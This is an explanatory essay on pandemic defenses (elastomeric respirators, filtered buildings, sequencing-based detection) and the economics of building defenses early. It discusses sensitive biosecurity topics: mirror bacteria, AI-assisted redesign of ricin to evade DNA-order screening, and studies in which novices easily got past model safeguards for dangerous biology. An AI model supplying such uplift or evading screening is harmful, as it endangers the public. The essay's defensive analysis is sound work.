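Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity program at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), thinks preparing for more diseases is a good way for a government to handle natural ones but would fail against a determined attacker. The Soviet weapons program worked on hybrids of smallpox and Ebola, and on a strain of plague that resisted more than 15 kinds of antibiotics. A country that had prepared for plague by stocking the standard drug would have had no treatment for that strain.

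Most lists would also have left out mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that mirror each other, but all known life builds its DNA from right-handed molecules and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so the immune systems of people, animals and plants might not recognize it. It could also survive in soil and dust. Snyder-Beattie told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that if someone released such an organism, the chance of catastrophe was probably more than 10 percent but not more than 80. Antibiotics wouldn't be enough, because people would have to take them every day for life, and total US production would cover only about a tenth of the population.

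AI makes lists of known threats even less reliable. Moulange told 80,000 Hours that Microsoft researchers used AI tools to redesign the poison ricin so that software that screens orders for synthetic DNA didn't recognize it. They never made the poison, so they could only predict that the new versions would work. Ricin also can't spread from person to person, and disguising a whole virus would be much harder.

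In October 2025, Snyder-Beattie published a plan with four parts: respirators, buildings that keep germs out, early detection, and medical treatments that scientists develop once they know the threat. The first three rely on what every pathogen must do to cause a catastrophe. It must get into people's bodies, spread widely and make people ill, which gives defenders a chance to detect it.

He accepts that attacking costs far less than defending. After September 11, the United States spent more than $1 billion on smallpox vaccine for its whole population. A researcher later made horsepox, a closely related virus, for about $100,000. The defense therefore cost about 10,000 times as much as the attack might, or 1,000 times as much if the attacker had to spend ten times as much to evade screening and acquire the skills.

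Defenders can still win if they are willing to pay. Snyder-Beattie imagines ten people, each in one of ten connected boxes. If an attacker releases a germ into the first box, the defender may be unable to save the person in it but can put up a wall to protect the other nine.

### Masks for the people who have to go out

The masks he recommends are elastomeric respirators, which have a reusable rubbery facepiece and replaceable filters. A protection factor of 100 means that the wearer breathes in a hundredth of the germs in the surrounding air. If an infected person wears the same kind of mask, and it also filters the air they breathe out, the two reductions multiply:

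100 × 100 = 10,000

Suppose a power plant worker would breathe in 1,000 infectious particles from a colleague during a shift. If only the worker wears a mask, the number falls to ten. If both wear masks, it falls to an average of 0.1, so the worker would breathe in none on about nine shifts in ten.

These figures assume that the masks fit and stay on. If both masks seal badly and each provide a factor of only ten, the combined factor is 100. If the two colleagues take off their masks together for half an hour of an eight-hour shift, they get at least a sixteenth of the exposure they would get without masks, so the combined factor falls from 10,000 to about 16. A clean room to eat lunch in would raise that factor much more than better filters would.

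Health workers dislike these masks because they look frightening, make it harder to talk, and collect moisture inside. Snyder-Beattie expects people to put up with this when infection would mean certain death. He is probably right about a disease that deadly, but people might be less careful with a disease that killed one in 200 of those infected, which could still kill 40 million people if everyone in the world caught it. Masks at least avoid the main problem with the smallpox campaign, since nobody has to accept the risks of a vaccine to be ready.

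He estimates that the United States could stockpile 30 million respirators for less than $500 million, or about $17 each. He gives current prices of $20 to $80, and at $50 the stockpile would cost $1.5 billion, so his estimate depends on making respirators cheaper. He told Wiblin that the price might fall to $10 or even $5, and some overseas manufacturers already claim to sell them for less than $5. At $10, the stockpile would cost $300 million, and each respirator would cost 50 cents a year if it kept for 20 years.

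Estimates of how many Americans would have to leave home to keep power, water and hospitals running range from 12 million to 45 million. A stockpile of 30 million masks could be more than enough or 15 million short. Britain could buy a $10 mask for everyone in the country for about $700 million, comparable to the £560 million it spent on antivirals.

Snyder-Beattie wants most critical workers to have a mask within 24 hours of an emergency. He suggests that donors could pay for the masks and their delivery even if governments did not, so that a water engineer, for example, would find one on the doorstep the next morning. This would require a warehouse and an up-to-date list of workers and their addresses. Britain's Tamiflu losses show how much can go wrong with storage and delivery even after a government has paid for the right product.

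### Rooms where people can take the masks off

If a disease spreads only from person to person, most people can eat and sleep safely by staying home and keeping their distance. Mirror bacteria would be much harder to avoid, because they could blow in through a window from an infected tree. Outdoors, a mask would cut exposure only by a factor of 100, because bacteria from the soil wouldn't pass through a second mask first, and Snyder-Beattie isn't confident that would be enough.

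He would use air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps where people can install them. He is also interested in glycol vapors, which kill germs in the air. Smoke machines already use propylene glycol, and American factories make enough of a related chemical, triethylene glycol, to continuously treat all the country's industrial floor space and some of its homes. The vapor appears safe to breathe, but he wants more research on its safety and effectiveness.

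His most speculative idea is that people could protect their own homes. They might use insulation as a filter and a furnace fan to blow in clean air, so that air leaks out through gaps instead of coming in. His test is whether a randomly chosen group, given instructions and using materials they already have or can get from a stockpile, can convert a building within two weeks and reduce germs from outside at least a thousandfold. Nobody has run this test yet. If this is possible, he thinks researchers could get there by the end of 2027 for perhaps $5–10 million a year.

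### Twenty-seven days

Masks are no use if nobody knows to wear them. HIV spread for decades before scientists discovered it, because infected people usually have no serious symptoms for eight to ten years. An airborne virus with a similar delay could infect most of the world before anyone fell seriously ill.

Snyder-Beattie would look for such a virus with metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, instead of testing for a particular germ. He wants officials to recognize any new pathogen at least a month before most people have caught it. He estimates that this means finding it when 0.1 percent of people have been infected, if the number doubles every three days. The number of doublings from 0.1 percent to 50 percent is

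log₂(50 / 0.1) = log₂(500) ≈ 9

and nine doublings take 27 days. That is slightly less than a month, though growth would slow as fewer uninfected people remained, which adds about three days.

By then, eight million people worldwide would already have been infected. Finding the pathogen at 0.05 percent instead would gain only three days, and a week of arguing over whether the result was real would more than cancel that gain. So officials have to agree beforehand on how they will respond to an alarming result. Snyder-Beattie estimates that a first version of the detection system would cost less than $100 million a year.

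Even if a vaccine took only nine months, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, people would have to rely on masks and clean rooms for about eight months after the 27 days. The filters in his preferred masks last six months, so a stockpile would need spares.

He thinks all three pillars could be in place by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. A mask stockpile would still cost far more than making a virus, but people could use the same masks against whichever virus came.

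### Can better air stop measles?

Vitalik Buterin also favors defenses that don't depend on the disease, but he wants them to stop an outbreak from growing instead of protecting workers through the worst of one. His measure is R0, the average number of people that one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks if that number falls below one. He guesses that better air could cut transmission fourfold, that tests which immediately tell people to stay home could cut it threefold, and that strengthening the immune defenses in people's airways could cut it by another factor of 1.5:

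4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

This is the basis for his claim that such measures could stop every known airborne disease, including measles. Scientists usually put the R0 of measles at 12 to 18. An 18-fold reduction would lower that to between 0.67 and 1, so the claim holds for all but the top of the range, where the outbreak would neither grow nor shrink. But Buterin gives his total as "perhaps 10-20x". With a tenfold reduction, each measles patient would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 people, and the disease would spread.

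Multiplying the three numbers also assumes that each measure works equally well on whatever transmission the others leave. In practice, they could all miss the same places. Suppose a tenth of transmission happens in crowded homes with no filters, no tests and no immune treatment, and the other nine-tenths falls 18-fold. The total is then

0.1 + 0.9 / 18 = 0.15

of what it was, which is a reduction of less than sevenfold. A disease as contagious as measles, with an R0 of 15, would still have each patient infecting more than two others. One with an R0 of three, roughly that of the first strain of COVID, would die out.

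That makes Buterin's measures more promising against most pandemics than against the worst case he chose. They also require far more installation than a mask stockpile, since the air has to be clean in most of the buildings where people meet. Buterin excludes mirror bacteria, and this arithmetic doesn't apply to them because people would catch them from the environment as well as from each other.

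### How much AI helps an attacker

The case for preparing quickly depends partly on whether AI is making biological attacks easier. AI models do very well on written tests. The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test are about what went wrong in a laboratory experiment, and people can't answer them by searching the internet. Expert virologists scored 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. By 2026, the latest models scored between 55 and 61 percent.

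Language models also help beginners with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Almost 90 percent of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

Laboratory work produced a very different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and made cells glow green. Half the participants could use the best models of the time, with the filters for dangerous questions switched off, and half had only the internet. Four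 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

The trial doesn't rule out that AI helped. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells and succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further through most of the procedures. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds.

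The study also tested models from mid-2025, which made many mistakes. Participants often asked for the wrong materials because a model had given them the wrong DNA sequence. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* describes an analysis of the participants' chats by SecureBio and RAND, which found that bad advice was a frequent barrier, as well as a lack of hands-on skill. This makes the result less reassuring, since developers can probably fix bad advice faster than a chatbot can teach hands-on skills. Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single model.

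Developers have been more cautious than the trial alone would suggest. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training build biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. That is a much weaker claim than finding that the models do help. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that in April 2026, after experts described getting detailed advice on weaponizing pathogens from several chatbots, the companies replied that the answers reflected public information and didn't enable real-world harm.

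Few people want to carry out such an attack. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, says people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. Those who want to kill on a large scale rarely have the skills. But Moulange points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda tried to make biological weapons and made basic mistakes, some of which an AI model could now help people avoid.

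All this evidence is about misuse. As of October 2026, there was no public evidence that an AI agent had started a biological weapons project on its own, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. Masks and clean air can protect against unknown pathogens, but they wouldn't stop an AI system that used another kind of weapon.

Uncertainty about AI doesn't weaken the case for these defenses much, because they also work against natural diseases. Snyder-Beattie cites a Center for Global Development estimate that there is about an even chance of another pandemic at least as bad as COVID within 25 years. A mask that lasts 20 years could be useful even if AI never helps a terrorist, so faster AI progress is mainly a reason to buy the masks sooner.

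### What governments were paying for by late 2026

Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant to speed up research on diseases, medicines and vaccines, and to keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon. This work mostly supports the fourth pillar and efforts to prevent an attack.

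The United States had introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts cautiously praised. Earlier in the year, though, it had cut some biodefense funding and oversight and left important federal posts empty.

Work on detection was at an earlier stage when Snyder-Beattie published his plan, with researchers running pilot projects to find slow-acting pathogens by sequencing. The startup Radical Numerics has since built a model that it says can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection.

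The British lab and the American DNA rules don't supply respirators or clean the air in buildings. In late 2025, Snyder-Beattie was still hiring manufacturing and logistics experts to get the respirators made and delivered. He estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world worked full-time on defenses against the worst biological catastrophes.

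## What early action costs and when waiting pays

Respirators would help against almost any airborne disease, but many other defenses would also be broadly useful, and a government can't buy them all. For each one, it has to compare the cost of building it now with the cost and risks of waiting, including the risk that a response comes too late.

### A break-even rule

Suppose building a defense now costs C, and the defense then works. If the government waits, it spends nothing unless the threat appears, which has probability f. It then pays c for a response, which works in time with probability q. If the response is late, society suffers a loss L. The average cost of waiting is

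f × [c + (1 − q)L]

Building now is cheaper if C is less than this. Moving the cost of the response to the other side gives

f(1 − q)L > C − fc

The left side is the average loss from responding too late. The right side is the government's cost of building now minus its expected cost of responding. In the timing formula's terms, q is the chance that the work can be finished within the warning time.

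The following two cases use invented figures covering 20 years. In the first, a government can stockpile masks. In the second, it can rewrite all the software that runs critical infrastructure, or wait and repair only the systems that attackers threaten.

| Invented figures | Mask stockpile | Full software rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of building now (C) | $0.5bn | $100bn |
| Cost of a response (c) | $0.25bn | $5bn |
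| Chance of the threat (f) | 2% | 20% |
| Chance the response works in time (q) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Loss if it doesn't (L) | $1,000bn | $1,000bn |
| Average loss from a late response, f(1 − q)L | $2bn | $40bn |
| Extra cost of building now, C − fc | About $0.5bn | $99bn |
| Cheaper choice | Build | Wait |

The software threat is ten times as likely as the threat the masks protect against, and the response to it fails twice as often, but rewriting the software costs 200 times as much as the masks.

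People who disagree about the danger could still agree on both decisions. The masks are worth buying if the chance of the threat is above about 0.5 percent, while the rewrite is worth paying for only if that chance is above about 49 percent. Forecasters who put the chance at 5 percent and 30 percent would both buy the masks and postpone the rewrite.

If AI cut the cost of the rewrite to $40 billion, the government should start immediately. This is why IFP wants officials to watch the falling price of formal verification.

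### What readiness is worth

A government that decides against the rewrite still faces a one-in-five chance that its response to an attack will fail. Suppose it could raise q from 0.8 to 0.95 by training repair teams, signing contracts in advance and testing backup systems. The average loss from a late response would fall from $40 billion to $10 billion, so these preparations would be worth up to $30 billion.

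If preparations to build the defense quickly cost $10 billion, the average total would be $21 billion, including the response itself. Waiting without preparing would cost $41 billion on average, and the rewrite would cost $100 billion. So the best choice in this case is to postpone the defense and spend the $10 billion on being able to build it quickly.

### What the rule leaves out

Real defenses often work only some of the time. If the government had to choose between masks that work 80 percent of the time and a response that works 90 percent of the time, it should wait and respond. But it can usually do both. Waiting costs $2 billion on average, so masks that worked only one time in four would save about $0.5 billion, just enough to pay for themselves. This assumes that the masks and the response fail for unrelated reasons. If the same outdated address list delayed both, having both would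 add much less protection.

Upkeep can erase the advantage of a cheap defense. Storing the masks for $50 million a year would add $1 billion over 20 years, and replacing them once would add another $0.5 billion, bringing the total to $2 billion, about the same as the average cost of waiting. A defense can also become obsolete before it wears out. For example, the government might finish its software rewrite just before AI made a better version cheap.

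Some defenses are useful even if nobody attacks. If the new software also prevented $60 billion of ordinary crime and breakdowns, its net cost would fall to $40 billion and the rewrite would be the slightly better choice. A visible defense may also discourage an attack, though this reduces losses further only if the defense is imperfect, since a perfect one would prevent them anyway. But the attacker may choose another target instead.

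Threats can also arrive together, a particular worry in a takeoff. A repair team that could handle one attack might face an epidemic and a power failure in the same month. If that lowered q in the software case from 0.8 to 0.5, the average loss from a late response would rise to $100 billion, and even the full rewrite would be slightly cheaper than waiting. Someone who estimates q separately for each threat will miss this effect.

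### The value of deciding later

The rule treats the decision as final, but a government that waits can decide again next year, when it may know more. Economists call the benefit of keeping that choice open "option value."

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, the economist Robert Pindyck (1990) describes a company that can build a factory for $800. The factory will make one widget a year forever, at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the widgets are worth $1,100 today, so building now brings a profit of $300.

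If the company waits a year, it can see whether the price rises and build only if it does. It misses the first year's sale and may never build at all, but this plan is worth $386 today. The ability to wait is therefore worth $86. Building at once would be better only if the factory cost less than $642. *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, by McDonald and Siegel, reports simulations in which it could be best to wait until a project's benefits were twice its cost.

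Waiting has option value only if the company can't recover its money after building and can still build later. Pindyck points out that this value matters less when there is little time to delay or delay is expensive.

A defense has the same trade-off. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a $10 billion defense would remove a 2 percent chance of losing $1 trillion, and that no later response could work. Building now prevents an average loss of $20 billion, for a net gain of $10 billion. But suppose also that tests within a year will show that the danger is either 4 percent or zero, with equal chances. If the government waits for the tests and builds only if the danger is real, its average gain is $15 billion.

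That calculation assumes that no attack comes during the year. If a tenth of the danger falls in that year, waiting loses $2 billion of protection but is still better than building now. If half of it does, waiting loses $10 billion and the government should build now. The two choices are equally good when a quarter of the danger falls in that year. A faster takeoff would put more of the danger in the year of waiting, so waiting for the same test results would be worth less.

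### Mistakes that can't be undone

Option value can also favor acting early. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) compares two kinds of irreversibility that an ordinary cost-benefit calculation leaves out. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years, and damage to a forest may be permanent, which is a reason to act before the evidence is complete.

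Which effect matters more depends on the case. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains that both effects grow with the amount of uncertainty and with how quickly people will resolve it. He adds that if damage becomes catastrophic beyond some unknown point, people should act earlier and more strongly, but this doesn't determine how much earlier.

Early actions against AI threats also vary in how reversible they are. American health departments could not recover the staff time they spent on smallpox vaccination. A developer that pauses training can start again, as OpenAI did after 11 days, but it can't recover the lost time. But a successful takeover might be the most permanent loss, so waiting to learn more about that risk is worth less than waiting to learn more about ordinary hacking.

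Governments can also make mistakes less damaging by starting small. A city could install air filters in ten schools and measure the results before rebuilding the ventilation in every school.

### Which work to do first

People can spend time too early, as well as money. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asks when an hour of work is worth most. He begins with a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or what would help. Someone who spends ten years on AI safety may find that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, that other researchers would have solved it anyway, or that later tools would have made the work much easier.

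Other kinds of work are worth more if people do them early. Redirecting a large effort helps more the sooner it happens, because less work goes into the wrong problem. Skills and better organization remain useful for years. Some early work also produces more work later. Ord thinks an hour spent persuading others to join a cause could produce a hundred hours of their labor.

The last reason to start early is that some tasks must be done in sequence, like building the floors of a skyscraper. Ord is least sure about this reason. The business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead, but many public defenses take much longer.

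Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. These are rough judgments, and he makes exceptions for early research that shows whether a danger is real or makes a field respectable enough to attract other scientists.

Ord recommended spending the next decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and the decades after that more on particular risks. He based this partly on a survey in which the median expert gave AI an even chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040. That first decade ended in 2024. Under his schedule, direct work on particular risks should now get a larger share of effort than when he wrote, even if the forecast hasn't changed.

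His argument also supports flexible resources, such as money or a trained emergency team, because nearsightedness matters less for them.

### The price of spare vaccine factories

In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, the economists Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) estimate in detail what early preparation is worth by comparing two ways of making vaccines. In one, governments spend $60 billion now on factories and supplies, then $5 billion a year to maintain them. In the other, they wait for a pandemic and then mount a fast, well-funded response, building as much as they can and starting before regulators have approved any vaccine.

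With the early factories, the world could vaccinate 70 percent of its people within six months, about seven months sooner than if it waited. Discounting future amounts to their value today, the study gives these averages:

| Vaccination in the next major pandemic | Build early | Wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $785bn | $246bn | $539bn |
| Costs, after renting out spare factories | $50bn | $15bn | $35bn |
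| Net benefits | $735bn | $231bn | $504bn |

In the study, building vaccine factories early is the better choice even though the economists put the chance of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID at only about 1 percent a year. They also account for vaccines that fail, people who refuse them, and new technology that makes the factories obsolete. Waiting became the better choice only when they made pandemics 20 times rarer, or lowered from 50 percent to 3 percent the share of the remaining harm that vaccines could prevent.

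These results come from a model and depend on its estimates of factory costs and how quickly factories can expand. If AI helped companies expand production much faster during a pandemic, the seven-month advantage would shrink. Designing a vaccine faster wouldn't have the same effect. Producing enough COVID vaccine for 70 percent of the world took about two years, and most of the delay came from increasing production after approval.

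Glennerster and colleagues also suggest a way to reduce upkeep. Governments would pay companies an annual fee to reserve factories, which could make other vaccines in normal years. The companies would earn money and find out whether the equipment worked. During COVID, a reserve factory run by Emergent BioSolutions failed because of contamination.

The study's method is of little help with takeover. It values a life at $1.3 million, a worldwide average, so the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of about $10 quadrillion. A defense that reduced the chance of this by one in a million would be worth $10 billion. But nobody can measure whether secure power grids would reduce it by one in a million, one in a hundred or not at all. With a loss that large, almost any spending on an effective defense looks worthwhile, so the argument has to be about whether the defense would work.

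### Why governments buy too little

Even if building vaccine factories early is a good investment, countries may hold back partly because each can benefit from the others' spending. A country with its own factories competes less for scarce supplies during a pandemic, which helps countries that built none. Glennerster and colleagues calculate that the United States would still gain $61 billion by acting alone, and Brazil $15 billion. Yet after demand for COVID vaccines fell, companies were reportedly closing some of the factories that the world would need in the next pandemic.

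Elections may also discourage governments from spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in more than 3,000 American counties between 1988 and 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but, on average, didn't respond to spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of future damage.

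If the masks guard against a 2 percent risk spread evenly over 20 years, only 0.4 percent falls within one four-year term. Under the break-even rule, a president who counted only that term would wait, because waiting would lose $0.4 billion on average and building would cost about $0.5 billion extra. The country as a whole would still do better to buy the masks.

Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, model elections in which politicians know their own motives but voters don't. Voters in the model are fully rational and certain that their leaders spend too little on prevention, but still reelect them at very high rates.

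More recent evidence suggests that voters want prevention more than election results imply. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021. 69 percent said the government should prioritize preventing disasters, while 20 percent chose relief. Prevention stayed ahead after people read arguments for both, and it had majority support even among people who distrusted the government. Local and state ballot measures on disaster prevention were also as likely to pass as other measures.

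These findings don't necessarily contradict the election results. Survey respondents know which policy they are being asked about, but voters may never hear that a governor strengthened a levee. Gilens and colleagues suggest that officials don't publicize prevention because they wrongly believe voters don't care about it. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) quotes Short as saying that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, has bipartisan support, and is clearly explained.

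That may be harder to achieve with AI. The survey asked about natural disasters and disease, which people have experienced, but few voters can picture an AI system attacking a water company. Officials could start with defenses that people can see. In the election study, relief was mostly payments to individuals, while preparation mostly paid for things that whole communities shared. But preparation can also go to individuals. Nurses who were sent respirators at home, for example, would know they had received them.
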